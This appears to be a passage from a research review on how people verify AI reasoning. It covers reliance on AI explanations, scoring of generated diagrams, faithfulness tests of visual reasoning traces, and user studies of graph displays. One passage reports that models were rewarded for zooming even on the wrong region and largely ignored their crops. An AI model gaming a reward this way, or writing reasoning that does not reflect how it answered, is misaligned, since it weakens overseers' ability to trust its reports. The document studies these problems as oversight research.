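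Fernandes and colleagues don't report separate scores for the questions the AI got right and wrong, but the total scores set a lower limit on the share of the AI's errors that people corrected. Somebody who always copied the AI would score 5, so people who saw only its answers must have corrected at least 24% of its errors on average. The minimum is 22% with summaries and 9% with full traces. The full-trace group may have missed more errors, rejected more correct answers, or both.

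No format helped people judge their own work. Their confidence was poorly calibrated, with average Brier scores ranging from 0.289 with bare answers to 0.342 with full traces. Reporting 50% confidence every time would have given a better score of 0.25.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave ten similar questions to 80 science and engineering students in four groups of 20. ChatGPT-5 answered six of the questions correctly. The researchers measured how often students agreed with its right answers and how often they recovered from its wrong ones, meaning they rejected the wrong answer and chose the right one.

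| What students saw | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Recovery rose by 20 points and agreement with right answers by almost 27. If the explanations had only persuaded students, recovery would have fallen. Students with ChatGPT-5's explanations were also the only group to do better than the AI's own 60%. No group worked without the AI, so it is unclear whether they did better than students could alone. Two thirds of the improvement in accuracy came from following right answers, and the students still left more than half of the wrong ones uncorrected.

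The gain in accuracy is large and statistically clear, but the gain in recovery is less certain because it is based on 80 judgments per group and has a standard error of at least 7.5 points. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, and one set is probably a copying mistake.

The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which students choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In an experiment with 100 students, those working alone got 24.6% right, and every group with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Students who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with 84.2% of its right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. For students who saw another model's probabilities instead, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%, although the differences could be due to chance.

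In a smaller experiment, 27 students solved each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they used different comparison groups. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, explanations compared favorably with the bare claim but less favorably with the passages. Cohen and colleagues compared explanations with bare answers, so their result is compatible with the finding that people accept fewer errors when they read the source. The comparison group can't explain why their result differs from that of Fernandes and colleagues, who also used bare answers.

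One possible reason is that the explanations covered different things. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on every answer option and showed its text unedited, so a student who doubted the chosen option could compare it with the alternatives. Fernandes and colleagues used summaries of how the model reached its answer. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues asked Claude to explain only the best choice, and recovery was low. This is consistent with the idea that one-sided text makes errors harder to notice, but the puzzle experiment also used a different task and a different model.

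Si and colleagues directly compared one-sided explanations with two-sided ones, though the two-sided version also left out ChatGPT's single verdict. The two-sided version raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's usual explanation was wrong and lowered it from 87% to 73% when that explanation was right. People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hardly changed. This is experimental evidence that arguing both sides makes people less willing to accept an answer, but it is an inference that covering every option helped the law students tell right answers from wrong ones.

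The reviewers' skill may matter as well. The students could solve few of the visual puzzles, so they may have been unable to judge an explanation of one. They could probably follow a verbal argument better. But Cohen and colleagues didn't measure how well students did on the law-school questions alone, and there is also evidence against this idea. In the false-trust study by Palod and colleagues, every kind of text seemed to help people who couldn't solve the problem. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, the 39 people who had taken the exam scored slightly lower than the rest. None of these studies was designed to test whether skill matters.

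The studies also paid participants differently, and the effect of this difference is untested. Cohen and colleagues paid 10 shekels for each correct answer, with a minimum payment of 20 shekels. Fernandes and colleagues paid by the hour and offered a small bonus for estimating one's own score correctly, which gave people no financial reason to question the AI. The students may have read more carefully because of how they were paid.

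Experiments have only partly tested how the kind of error affects checking. Irons and colleagues found that explanations did more harm with lists and summaries than with single facts. Comments collected by Si and colleagues suggest that readers catch contradictions, but they could still miss errors that fit the rest of the text. In Tony's problem, for example, an explanation that divides by two because there are "two kinds of travelling day" contains no contradiction, so readers can find the mistake only by checking the explanation against the question. None of these experiments directly compared contradictory errors with consistent ones.

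The case for keeping evidence on the page is plausible but incomplete. The only direct test of adding full passages to an explanation was too small to settle the question, and the highlighting experiment shows that people can overlook errors even when they have all the information they need. Evidence probably helps most when the reviewer can confirm an answer by reading a sentence or two. In a maths problem, the reviewer may have all the facts but still has to check how the model used them.

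A single experiment could distinguish between two of these explanations. Researchers could show people the same right and wrong answers with no reasons, with reasons for the chosen option, or with reasons for every option, and give the source passages to half the people in each condition. These six groups would need roughly 750 people in total, based on the earlier calculation of 126 per group to detect a 10-point difference. Testing whether passages help more with one kind of explanation than another would require considerably more people.

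## Checking whether a generated diagram or image is accurate

A clean layout doesn't show that a diagram is accurate, because a program can arrange wrong boxes and arrows as neatly as right ones. Researchers therefore need to check the diagrams before testing them with reviewers. Otherwise, if reviewers miss a mistake in the reasoning, researchers can't tell whether diagrams are a poor aid to checking or these particular diagrams left the mistake out.

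An accurate diagram can be one that matches the source text or one that matches the facts, and the two can conflict when the text contains a mistake. For example, the solution to the problem about Tony's trips divides 168 by 2 instead of 3 and gets 84. A diagram that shows the division by 2 matches the solution and can help a reviewer find the mistake. If the model that draws the diagram changes the 2 to a 3, it hides the mistake, so matching the text matters more when a reviewer has to judge the answer.

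A diagram or image can be accurate and useful even if it played no part in producing the answer, such as when a model draws a diagram after it has answered. But when a model crops a photograph before it answers, people will assume that it used the crop, and researchers can test whether it did.

### Comparing a diagram with its source

Researchers can compare two diagrams by treating each as a graph, with boxes as nodes and arrows as edges. Liang and You (2025), in *DiagramEval*, compare generated diagrams with the original figures from research papers in four steps:

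1. Find the nodes. The diagrams are SVG files, which store each label as text with its position. A program joins pieces of text that are close together, and a vision model (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite) corrects the list, for instance by adding icons that have no label.
2. Find the edges. The same model gets the picture and the list of nodes, and lists every connection with its direction.
3. Match the nodes. A program pairs a generated node with a reference node if their texts are similar enough.
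4. Calculate precision and recall:

precision = matched nodes / all nodes in the generated diagram

recall = matched nodes / all nodes in the reference diagram

An invented box lowers precision, and a missing box lowers recall. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high. The same calculation works for arrows, where an arrow counts as a match only if it connects the same two boxes in the same direction.

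Liang and You score paths rather than single arrows. For every ordered pair of matched nodes, they check whether arrows lead from one to the other in each diagram, then compare the results. They do this because a diagram that goes straight from A to C, where the original goes from A through B to C, has often left out only a minor detail. However, their definition only counts paths through matched nodes. If the generated diagram omits B, the method finds no path from A to C in the original and counts the harmless shortcut as an error. Searching the whole original for paths would avoid this.

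A diagram of reasoning usually has no original figure to compare it with, so someone has to draw a reference diagram from the text or list which steps depend on which. This is practical for the few dozen items in a typical study.

### One reversed arrow

Suppose an investigation into a web shop's bad week finds that a software update slowed down the database, with several consequences. A correct diagram has eight boxes and nine arrows:

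- software update → slow database
- slow database → slow pages
- slow database → failed payments
- slow pages → customers leave
- customers leave → lower sales
- failed payments → lower sales
- failed payments → customers pay twice
- failed payments → more support calls
- customers pay twice → more support calls

A model draws this diagram but reverses the first arrow, so engineers appear to have installed the update because the database was already slow. A manager who saw only the diagram would keep the update and look for another cause, whereas reading the report would have led them to remove it.

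| What the score compares | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 8/8 = 100% | 8/8 = 100% |
| Single arrows | 8/9 = 89% | 8/9 = 89% |
| Paths | 13/14 = 93% | 13/20 = 65% |

The box scores are perfect, and the arrow scores are 89%. Path recall is much lower because the correct diagram has a path from the update to each of the other seven boxes, and the generated one has none of these paths. If the model had instead reversed the last arrow, between paying twice and support calls, the arrow scores would be the same, but both path scores would be 95%, and the advice about the update would still hold.

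Path scores can also miss errors. A diagram without the arrow from failed payments to support calls would score 100%, because the route through paying twice remains. So it helps to read the list of mismatches as well as the score, and to decide in advance which conclusion a reader should be able to draw from each diagram.

Numbers in calculations need to be compared exactly, because a text comparison would probably match labels as similar as "number of trips: 2" and "number of trips: 3". Liang and You also instructed their vision model to delete boxes that contain only numbers. This makes sense for most figures in research papers, but it would remove much of a diagram of Tony's trips.

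The vision model can make mistakes when it extracts arrows. Two researchers checked one extracted arrow per diagram and found that it existed in about 86% of the original figures and 90% of the generated ones. This error rate is close to the one-in-nine error in the example, so an automatic score can't reliably reveal a single reversed arrow. The researchers also didn't measure how many arrows the vision model missed. When a model writes its diagram as code, a program can avoid these extraction mistakes by reading the arrows directly from the code.

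For comparing large batches of diagrams, the node and path F1 scores are still better than the usual alternative, CLIPScore, which measures the overall resemblance between a picture and a description or another picture. Researchers rated whether each of 50 generated diagrams expressed the same logic as the original. The F1 scores correlated with these ratings at 0.43 for nodes and 0.41 for paths, compared with only 0.11 and 0.08 for the two versions of CLIPScore. One diagram got a perfect CLIPScore because it contained all the text in the description, although it had no clear flow and a path score of zero.

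### What goes wrong in generated diagrams

Liang and You had three models draw figures for 361 papers from a 2025 computer vision conference. All three models are now old.

| Model | Drawn boxes that matched | Original boxes found | Drawn paths that matched | Original paths found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47% | 31% | 23% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% | 37% | 25% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29% | 51% | 34% | 21% |

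Claude reproduced the most boxes from the original diagrams, partly because it drew so many, 32 on average compared with Llama's 11. Some mismatches are harmless, since there is more than one good way to draw a paper's method. But when researchers rated Gemini's diagrams for logic, without requiring the same boxes, they gave nearly half of them a score of zero.

More detailed evidence comes from class diagrams, which software engineers use to plan programs. The boxes stand for the kinds of things a program tracks, such as customers and orders, and the lines show how they relate. Models usually get the boxes right and make most of their mistakes in the lines. In *NOMAD*, Giannouris and Ananiadou (2025) asked GPT-4o to diagram a company database with 21 classes. Its F1 score was 0.95 for boxes. For lines, it was 0.88 when a match required only the right pair of boxes, and 0.52 when the type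 and direction of the line also had to be right. Dividing the work among several specialized prompts raised the stricter score from 0.52 to 0.92 on this database, but only from 0.46 to 0.50 on eight smaller exercises written by people.

In *UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs*, Liang, Liang and Wang (2026) found the same weakness in diagrams by GPT-4, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1. They compared the diagrams with experts' versions for three projects and counted errors in the lines around the most connected classes. Of the 47 errors, 37 were lines of the wrong type, 7 were missing lines and 3 were unnecessary lines. The models also left out 33 of 141 core classes (23%).

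None of these comparisons shows where an error began. In *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning traces as well as the finished code. They analysed 60 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 and 20 by the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro at the same 20 exercises, and sorted the errors into eleven types.

| Where the error arose | Types | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
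|---|---|---|---|
| Between the requirements and the reasoning | Invented class, invented relation, invented detail, missed requirement | 30.9% | 56.7% |
| Within the reasoning | Unsupported speculation, drifting from the goal, misuse of the notation | 20.9% | 37.5% |
| Between the reasoning and the diagram code | Dropped element, added element, contradiction, change of structure | 48.2% | 5.8% |

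For example, in one exercise a film shop orders a film when it isn't available, and R1 invented a supplier and a restocking order. In another, tables were made up of rows and columns, but R1 left out the columns. In a third, R1 planned to let many order lines refer to one product type, but its code allowed only one. Contradictions between the plan and the code were R1's most common error, at 20.0% of all errors, followed by invented details at 15.0% and elements that were in the code but not in the plan at 14.0%.

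These percentages are shares of all errors, including those in traces that never reached the diagram, so they don't show how many diagrams were faulty. The reported figures imply about 7.0 errors per attempt for R1 and 5.2 for V4-Pro. Errors between the reasoning and the code fell from about 3.4 per attempt to 0.3, while errors between the requirements and the reasoning rose from about 2.2 to 3.0. The newer model's diagrams seem to match its reasoning, but that reasoning still departs from the requirements. This conclusion is tentative because there were only 20 attempts, and the errors within the reasoning are especially uncertain because the annotators often disagreed about them.

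If the pattern holds, comparing a diagram with the model's trace will miss most errors, so researchers should compare it with the original requirements. An experiment by Rahmanian and colleagues with three other models is consistent with this. Telling the models to justify each class with a quotation from the requirements, and to follow similar rules, raised the average F1 score by 4.0 points. Adding a review of the code against the trace lowered the score slightly for two models and raised it slightly for the third.

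Researchers also have to decide what counts as an invention. Liang and colleagues marked models down for leaving out classes such as "administrator", which the experts had added although the requirements didn't mention them. Under Rahmanian and colleagues' rule, including such a class would have been an error. The stricter rule is better for a diagram of reasoning, because a box with no basis in the text shows a step that the model didn't write.

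### Checking a diagram against the world

A diagram that matches its source will repeat the source's mistakes. In some fields, a program can check a diagram against known laws. *PhyDrawGen* (Haque, Sakib and Arman, 2026) does this for introductory physics, where an arrow that points the wrong way is a false claim about a force.

Their system separates reading the problem from applying the physics. GPT-4o first turns the text into a scene description listing the objects and surfaces, their positions, and whether anything is moving. A solver, a conventional program with fixed rules, then works out the forces. Under its rules, gravity points straight down, the push from a surface is at right angles to that surface, friction runs along it, and the forces on an object at rest must add up to zero. Other rules cover light rays and electric charges. If the result breaks a rule, a vision model proposes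 a correction and the solver checks again, up to five times.

When a box rests on a 30° slope, gravity pulls it down the slope with a force equal to half its weight, and friction holds it back with an equal force. If the friction arrow points down the slope instead, the forces along the slope add up to the box's full weight, and the solver rejects the diagram. But if the problem says 40° and GPT-4o writes 30° in the scene description, the forces still balance, so the solver accepts a correct diagram of a different problem. As with machine-checked proofs, a person still has to compare the description with the original text, though that takes less work than checking the angle of every arrow.

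Haque and colleagues compared PhyDrawGen with three image models that drew diagrams directly from the problem text. The test set included standard textbook problems and problems with unusual objects, such as elephants and penguins. One AI judge estimated the angles of the arrows. Another saw only the problem and the diagram, and marked each kind of force as correct, wrong or missing.

| System | Angles correct, standard | Forces correct, standard | Angles correct, unusual | Forces correct, unusual |
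|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-image | 79.7% | 49.8% | 46.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.7% | 33.3% | 61.5% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.9% | 60.2% | 53.8% | 55.2% |
| PhyDrawGen | 94.7% | 65.8% | 92.3% | 53.6% |

PhyDrawGen has a large advantage in angles, but the angle score covers only arrows that the judge could match with an expected one, so a diagram that leaves out a force can still score well. Another measure uses a line detector and requires every expected arrow to be present. On standard problems, PhyDrawGen scored 78.9% on this measure, the same as GPT-5-image and below Gemini 3 Pro's 89.5%. However, a line detector may mistake the edge of an object for an arrow.

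On unusual objects, the judge of forces scored Gemini 3 Pro slightly higher than PhyDrawGen. Haque and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's richer pictures. If they are right, the pictures' appearance affected a score that was supposed to depend only on the forces.

The reference arrows are a bigger problem because the researchers calculated them from the same GPT-4o scene descriptions that PhyDrawGen used. If GPT-4o misread a problem, PhyDrawGen's wrong diagram could count as right and another model's correct diagram as wrong. The results are good evidence that a solver draws what the description implies, but weaker evidence that the description is true. Most fields have no such laws for a solver to apply. Somebody would have to look at the web shop's data, for example, to determine whether its customers left because of slow pages.

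A model's description of a photograph can be checked against the photograph itself. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model to pick out the sentences in a reasoning trace that describe the image and check each one against it. Models sometimes answered correctly after describing the image falsely, or incorrectly after describing it accurately. On one set of questions, 8.4% of a model's descriptive sentences were false, but only 35.0% of its answers were right. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged false sentences for the model to rewrite, the share of false sentences fell to 1.7% and accuracy rose to 39.7%. When a different model did the flagging, the share of false sentences fell to 2.1%, but accuracy also fell, to 32.0%. Uppaal and colleagues call their measure "visual faithfulness", but it measures whether the sentences are true, not whether the model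 used them to reach its answer.

### Did the image contribute to the answer?

Researchers can test whether a model used an intermediate image by changing the image and seeing whether the answer changes. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that zoom in on parts of a picture before they answer. The questions concerned small details in high-resolution images. In one condition, the researchers replaced each crop with another part of the picture that barely overlapped it and left the model's text unchanged. In the other, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the text.

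| Model and question set | Change in accuracy, text altered | Change in accuracy, crops replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, V* Bench | −13.1 points | −1.1 points |
| Pixel-Reasoner, V* Bench | −8.2 | −1.6 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 4K | −13.3 | −0.8 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 4K | −4.5 | −0.1 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 8K | −9.0 | +0.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 8K | −3.2 | −0.6 |

All the drops from altered text were statistically significant, and none of the changes from replaced crops were. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore their crops. They blame the training, which rewarded the models for zooming in even when they zoomed in on the wrong place.

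The result doesn't quite prove that the crops were useless. Suppose a model zooms in on a sign, writes that the sign is red, and answers "red". If researchers then replace the crop but keep the sentence, the model can still take its answer from the sentence, even though it needed the crop to write it. A stronger test would replace the crop and have the model regenerate everything after it. Inserting a mistake is also a more severe intervention than replacing a crop, since the mistake may state a wrong answer outright, whereas a model with a useless crop can still look at the full picture.

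Many of the crops were also poor. On V* Bench, GPT-4o judged that the crops supported the model's answer in 50.0% of cases for DeepEyes and 26.2% for Pixel-Reasoner. When GPT-4o answered the questions from the crops alone, it was right 59.4% of the time with DeepEyes's crops and 41.0% with Pixel-Reasoner's. Liu and colleagues then trained a model with a reward for small crops that contained enough information to answer the question. On the same question set, this model's crops supported its answer in 61.3% of cases, and a judge that saw only the crops answered 75.9% of the questions correctly. Replacing the crops lowered the model's accuracy by 3.7 points, a significant drop, but altering the text lowered it by 17.8 points, so the model still appeared to depend mostly on its text.

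*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) changes the original picture instead. An image editor removes one object, such as a backpack, and the researchers measure how much the model's answer probabilities shift and whether its written explanation mentions the object. A faithful explanation would mention the objects whose removal shifts the probabilities most. Across eight models and more than 5,000 pairs of pictures, the explanations didn't do this reliably. Some left out an object whose removal changed the probabilities a lot, and others mentioned one whose removal hardly changed them. Explanations written after the answer followed the shifts more closely than reasoning written before it, though one might expect a justification written afterwards to be less faithful.

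The same study shows that a simple pass-or-fail score can mislead. An explanation fails only if removing the object changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention the object. If removal changes 4% of a model's answers, the model scores 96% even if it never mentions the object. Measuring the correlation between mentions and probability shifts avoids this problem.

### What a reviewer can infer from a crop or sketch

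A sensible-looking crop can still help a reviewer verify an answer. If the question is what a dial shows and the crop clearly shows the needle at 40, the answer "40" is right, whether or not the model used the crop. The reviewer only has to check the full picture to make sure the crop shows the right dial. A crop of one dial isn't enough to verify an answer about the whole picture, such as how many dials there are.

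The crop isn't evidence that the model used the right part of the photograph and will do so again with the next one. A useless crop doesn't show that the answer is wrong either, since DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner were almost as accurate with crops of the wrong area. It only means that reviewers have to find the evidence in the picture themselves.

Reviewers need to be more careful with a sketch drawn by a model than with a crop of a photograph, because a crop shows only what was in the original. A model can add a line to a sketch that the problem doesn't mention or make two unequal angles look equal. Its answer may then agree with the sketch because both contain the same mistake, so a reviewer has to check the sketch against the problem before using it to check the answer.

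## Testing diagrams of reasoning with human reviewers

A diagram can match its text perfectly and still not help the person checking the answer. Three experiments compared structured displays of reasoning with plainer ones, and their results seem to conflict. In one, students checking school maths found more errors with a graph than with text. In another, plain steps worked better than more organized formats. In the third, a graph helped with verbal puzzles but hurt with visual ones. Some of the conflict comes from small samples, and some from differences in what the researchers varied.

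### One argument as a graph or as text

Wang and colleagues came closest to holding the content constant. For each puzzle, GPT-5.4 wrote a single argument map, and their system, Graphionale, turned the map into either a graph or ordinary text with headings and bullet points. In the graph, line colour and style distinguish support from objection, and readers can fold away branches. Each box shows a few keywords, and the full sentence appears when the reader points at it.

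The 204 participants each saw one format and one kind of puzzle. In the easy verbal puzzles, they used a list of a person's movements to work out when that person could have gone to the park. In the hard verbal puzzles, they put seven objects in order or tracked seven objects through a series of swaps. The visual puzzles were grids of shapes with a missing panel. Everybody answered 15 puzzles, first on their own and then again with the explanation. Five of the explanations argued for a wrong answer because the researchers had told the model to justify one. Participants needed more than 70% accuracy to earn a bonus, and always copying the AI would have given them 67%.

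The table gives the change in percentage points when people saw a graph instead of text. "Corrected" means they rejected a wrong answer and chose the right one.

| | Hard verbal puzzles | All verbal puzzles | All visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | −19.9 | −14.4 | about +11 |
| Wrong answers corrected | +18.2 | +12.7 | −23.3 |
| Right answers rejected | about +4 | about +3 | +18.6 |

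(The figures marked "about" follow from other estimates in the paper.)

On the hard verbal puzzles, the graph probably helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than only making them more suspicious. According to signal detection theory, suspicion alone would have raised their rejection rate for right answers by at least 8 percentage points, unless they accepted over 95% of right answers without the graph. The actual increase was about 4 points. If these changes carried over to an AI that is right 95% of the time, reviewers with the graph would catch about 10 more errors per 1,000 answers and reject about 36 more right answers. The graph would then be worthwhile if accepting an error is at least four times as bad as rejecting a right answer.

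However, each person saw only four hard puzzles with wrong explanations, and the analysis accounted for differences between people but not between puzzles. One or two explanations that happened to look odd as a graph could have produced much of the effect. The evidence that graphs help only with hard puzzles is even weaker. Each person saw only one easy puzzle with a wrong explanation, so the study could easily have missed a benefit on easy puzzles. If the overall average weights easy and hard puzzles equally, as such averages usually do, acceptance of wrong answers fell by about 9 points on the easy ones too.

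Among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking, the graph reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than it did among others, but it also increased rejection of right answers more. The graph may have affected them partly by making them more suspicious of answers in general.

### Why the visual puzzles went the other way

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to a mismatch between the display and the task. An argument graph shows how claims depend on each other, but someone checking a visual puzzle needs to compare each claim with the picture. Participants asked for help with that comparison, and even among those who saw text, 12 of the 44 who commented wanted marks on the puzzle itself.

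The two kinds of puzzle also tended to have different kinds of error. Before the experiment, two coders examined 60 explanations of wrong answers. Half contained a wrong conclusion drawn from sound evidence, mostly in the verbal puzzles. Another 43% contained false evidence, especially in the visual ones. A graph can help reviewers spot a bad inference because it connects the premises to the conclusion, but it can't show them that a statement about the picture is false. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of pictures from the effect of false premises. If the explanation of a verbal puzzle had misquoted a clue, the graph might not have helped reviewers there either.

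This may explain why the graph didn't help people find errors in the visual puzzles, but not why it made them reject so many right answers. The keywords may be part of the reason. In the instructions for shortening the text, a sentence saying that the sizes of the left-hand shapes cycle through medium, small and large becomes "left-shape sizes", "distribute-three" and "M, S, L". A reader has to decode these keywords before comparing them with the picture, and may not bother. People spent 28.2 seconds on each visual puzzle with the graph and 36.7 with the text.

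Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the graph gave people a false sense of understanding. That would explain why people accepted more wrong answers, though this increase was not among the significant changes and may not be real. The explanation fits less well with the large rise in rejected right answers, which suggests that many people ignored the graph and kept their own first answer. The researchers could check this by counting how often people changed their minds, since everyone answered before seeing the explanation.

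### A calculation graph for school maths

Zhou and colleagues tested their graphs of quantities and operations on 125 undergraduates, roughly 31 for each of four displays. One display was ordinary text. The other three showed the question and a summary of its quantities in a left-hand panel, gave each quantity its own colour, and had buttons for moving through the steps. The right-hand panel showed the solution as sentences in one display, as lines resembling a computer program in another, and as a graph in the third.

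| Display | Judgments correct | Faulty step named | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Each student saw nine wrong solutions and one right one, so anyone who rejected all ten would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. Zhou and colleagues wanted to cover nine kinds of error and thought a balanced set of 18 solutions would tire people out. They could have kept to ten solutions by giving each student five right ones and five wrong ones, each with a different kind of error, and varying the kinds between students.

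The graph group must still have rejected more of the wrong solutions than the text group, because one right solution per person is too few to account for a 12-point gap. If both groups accepted the right solution equally often, the graph group rejected about 13 points more of the wrong ones. But each group made only about 31 judgments of right solutions, so the difference in how often the groups rejected them has a margin of error of around 20 points, and the graph may have made students considerably more suspicious of correct work.

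Localization is better evidence, because a suspicious student still has to find the faulty step. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a random guess would be right at most a quarter of the time. Plain-text readers failed to name the faulty step in 33.9% of cases. Random guessing in all of those cases would have added at most 8.5 points to their score, but the graph group scored 19.1 points higher, so random guessing could account for less than half of the gain. The size of the gain is less certain, because Zhou and colleagues don't say whether they counted all the wrong solutions or only those that students rejected.

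The paper also has a reporting error. It gives the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for accuracy, localization and time, which would hardly ever happen with three different measurements. The result is least believable for time, where the groups differed by at most 7 seconds while individual times had a standard deviation of about 40. The comparisons between pairs of groups have separate values, but one of these, a Mann–Whitney U of 300.8 for interactive text, is impossible because U is always a multiple of 0.5. The value for localization with the graph is possible and implies a large effect. A randomly chosen graph reader would have done better than a randomly chosen text reader more than 80% of the time, counting ties as half. Unless that value is also a misprint, the improvement is too large to be explained by chance.

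The graph itself may not have caused the improvement. Interactive text had the same side panel, summary, colours and buttons, and it accounts for 13.2 of the 19.1 points gained in localization and 7.1 of the 12.1 points gained in accuracy. The graph scored another 5.9 and 5.0 points higher, but the three interactive displays did not differ significantly from each other. The study therefore gives good evidence that these features together help students find faulty steps, but only weak evidence that drawing the steps as a graph adds to the benefit. It also can't show which of the features matter. In an earlier study by Nguyen and colleagues, highlighting alone made students accept more wrong answers, so colour is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

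The students could presumably solve these problems themselves, since the problems were written for children. A display that makes the steps easy to follow may have a different effect on people who can't solve them.

### Six ways to write out a solution

All six formats in the study by Lim and colleagues were text. GPT-5 gave a direct answer, reasoned in plain steps, made several attempts and took a vote, wrote a plan before carrying it out, split the problem into sub-questions, or applied a general template. The study therefore tests whether organizing the text helps reviewers, and its results are not direct evidence against diagrams.

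Each of the 50 participants checked one problem in all six formats, in random order. Only some versions contained a deliberate error. By the later versions, people already knew the problem well, which may be why they noticed something wrong in 92–96% of the faulty versions, whatever the format. With rates this high, no format could do much better than the others at revealing that an error existed. The formats differed more in false alarms and in how well people located the error.

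| Format | False alarms | Faulty step named, if they picked a step | Faulty step named, all faulty versions | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 | 58% | 3 |
| Plain steps | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 | 88% | 11 |
| Several attempts | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 | 65% | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 | 50% | 13 |
| Sub-questions | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 | 73% | 11 |
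| Template | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 44% | 7 |

(Five people saw no difference in helpfulness.)

Lim and colleagues emphasize that the false-alarm rate was 7.7% with plain steps and 20.8% with sub-questions. These rates represent two and five false alarms, respectively. If the formats were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

The comparison is also slightly uneven because the mix of tasks differed. The problems covered arithmetic, logic and factual questions. For the factual questions, the researchers inserted errors only in the sub-question and template formats, because in the others they couldn't change a fact cleanly without altering the source passages. All 24 faulty plain-step versions must therefore have come from arithmetic and logic. If the three tasks had about equal numbers of participants, roughly 17 of the 26 correct plain-step versions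 were answers to factual questions, and people may raise fewer false alarms on those.

The results on locating errors are harder to dismiss. Of the people who picked a step in a faulty version, 21 of 22 picked the right one with plain steps, compared with 12 of 21 when the solution began with a plan. A gap that large would be rare by chance (p is about 0.004), though this is one of many possible comparisons. Plain steps had no clear advantage over sub-questions, where 19 of 21 people found the right step. A plan may give readers more than one plausible place to locate the error, since a mistake in the plan can show up again in the calculation. But Lim and colleagues generated each format with a different prompt, so the texts also differed in length, wording and detail.

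In another part of the study, people said which step in a separate problem introduced an important supporting fact. On a scale where 0 means they agreed no more than by chance and 1 means they always agreed, agreement was 0.30 for the plan format and only 0.05 for sub-questions. This suggests that organized text may not make the links between steps clear, since headings can show where one part of a solution ends and another begins without showing which earlier result a step depends on. Arrows could show those links, but the study didn't include any.

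### Marking the suspect steps

With the graphs tested so far, reviewers have to find the error themselves. ReasonDiag, the system in *When the Chain Breaks*, points to likely errors in much longer traces, some with over a hundred steps. It identifies the earlier steps each step relies on, checks factual claims against web pages, and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. It marks suspect steps in red and gives a red outline to later steps that depend on them.

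In one session, a mathematics student used a diagram to check a 97-step trace of a subtraction problem. She started at the final answer, which was outlined in red, and followed the red lines back to a step where the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit. In plain text, she would have had to search through the 97 steps to find the error.

Most red marks are false, though. On 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, the detector found an average of 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it marked were wrong. At those rates, if 10 of 100 sentences were faulty, it would mark 8 of them along with about 18 sound ones. A reviewer who checked only the red sentences would read about 26 instead of 100 and miss two errors. When asked directly whether each sentence was wrong, GPT-5 found fewer of the errors (66%), but 43% of its marks were correct.

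False marks also tend to come in groups. If the detector wrongly marks an early step, it may also mark many of the steps that rely on it. This pattern accounts for 44% of its false marks. In one trace, only about 5% of the marks were right. An experienced reviewer could clear such a group by checking the step where it began, but a less careful one might see many red marks and reject a correct answer.

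The researchers designed the detector to catch as many errors as possible, reasoning that a false mark adds only a little extra checking. That assumes reviewers check the marks and don't treat unmarked steps as safe, but the evaluation can't show whether they do. Sixteen people used ReasonDiag on two faulty traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but the researchers didn't score their answers, include a correct trace or give anybody plain text for comparison. The paper's conclusion that the system works better than reading plain text is therefore based on users' opinions. Some users also found the lines too dense to follow, and one said it became impossible to tell which steps were connected.

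### What people prefer

Wang and colleagues report that people preferred the format that helped them less for both kinds of puzzle. With verbal puzzles, where the graph helped, people who saw it were 0.76 points less satisfied on a 7-point scale than those who read text. With visual puzzles, where the graph hindered them, they were 0.74 points more satisfied. Each participant saw only one format, so the ratings come from separate groups and are not choices between the two.

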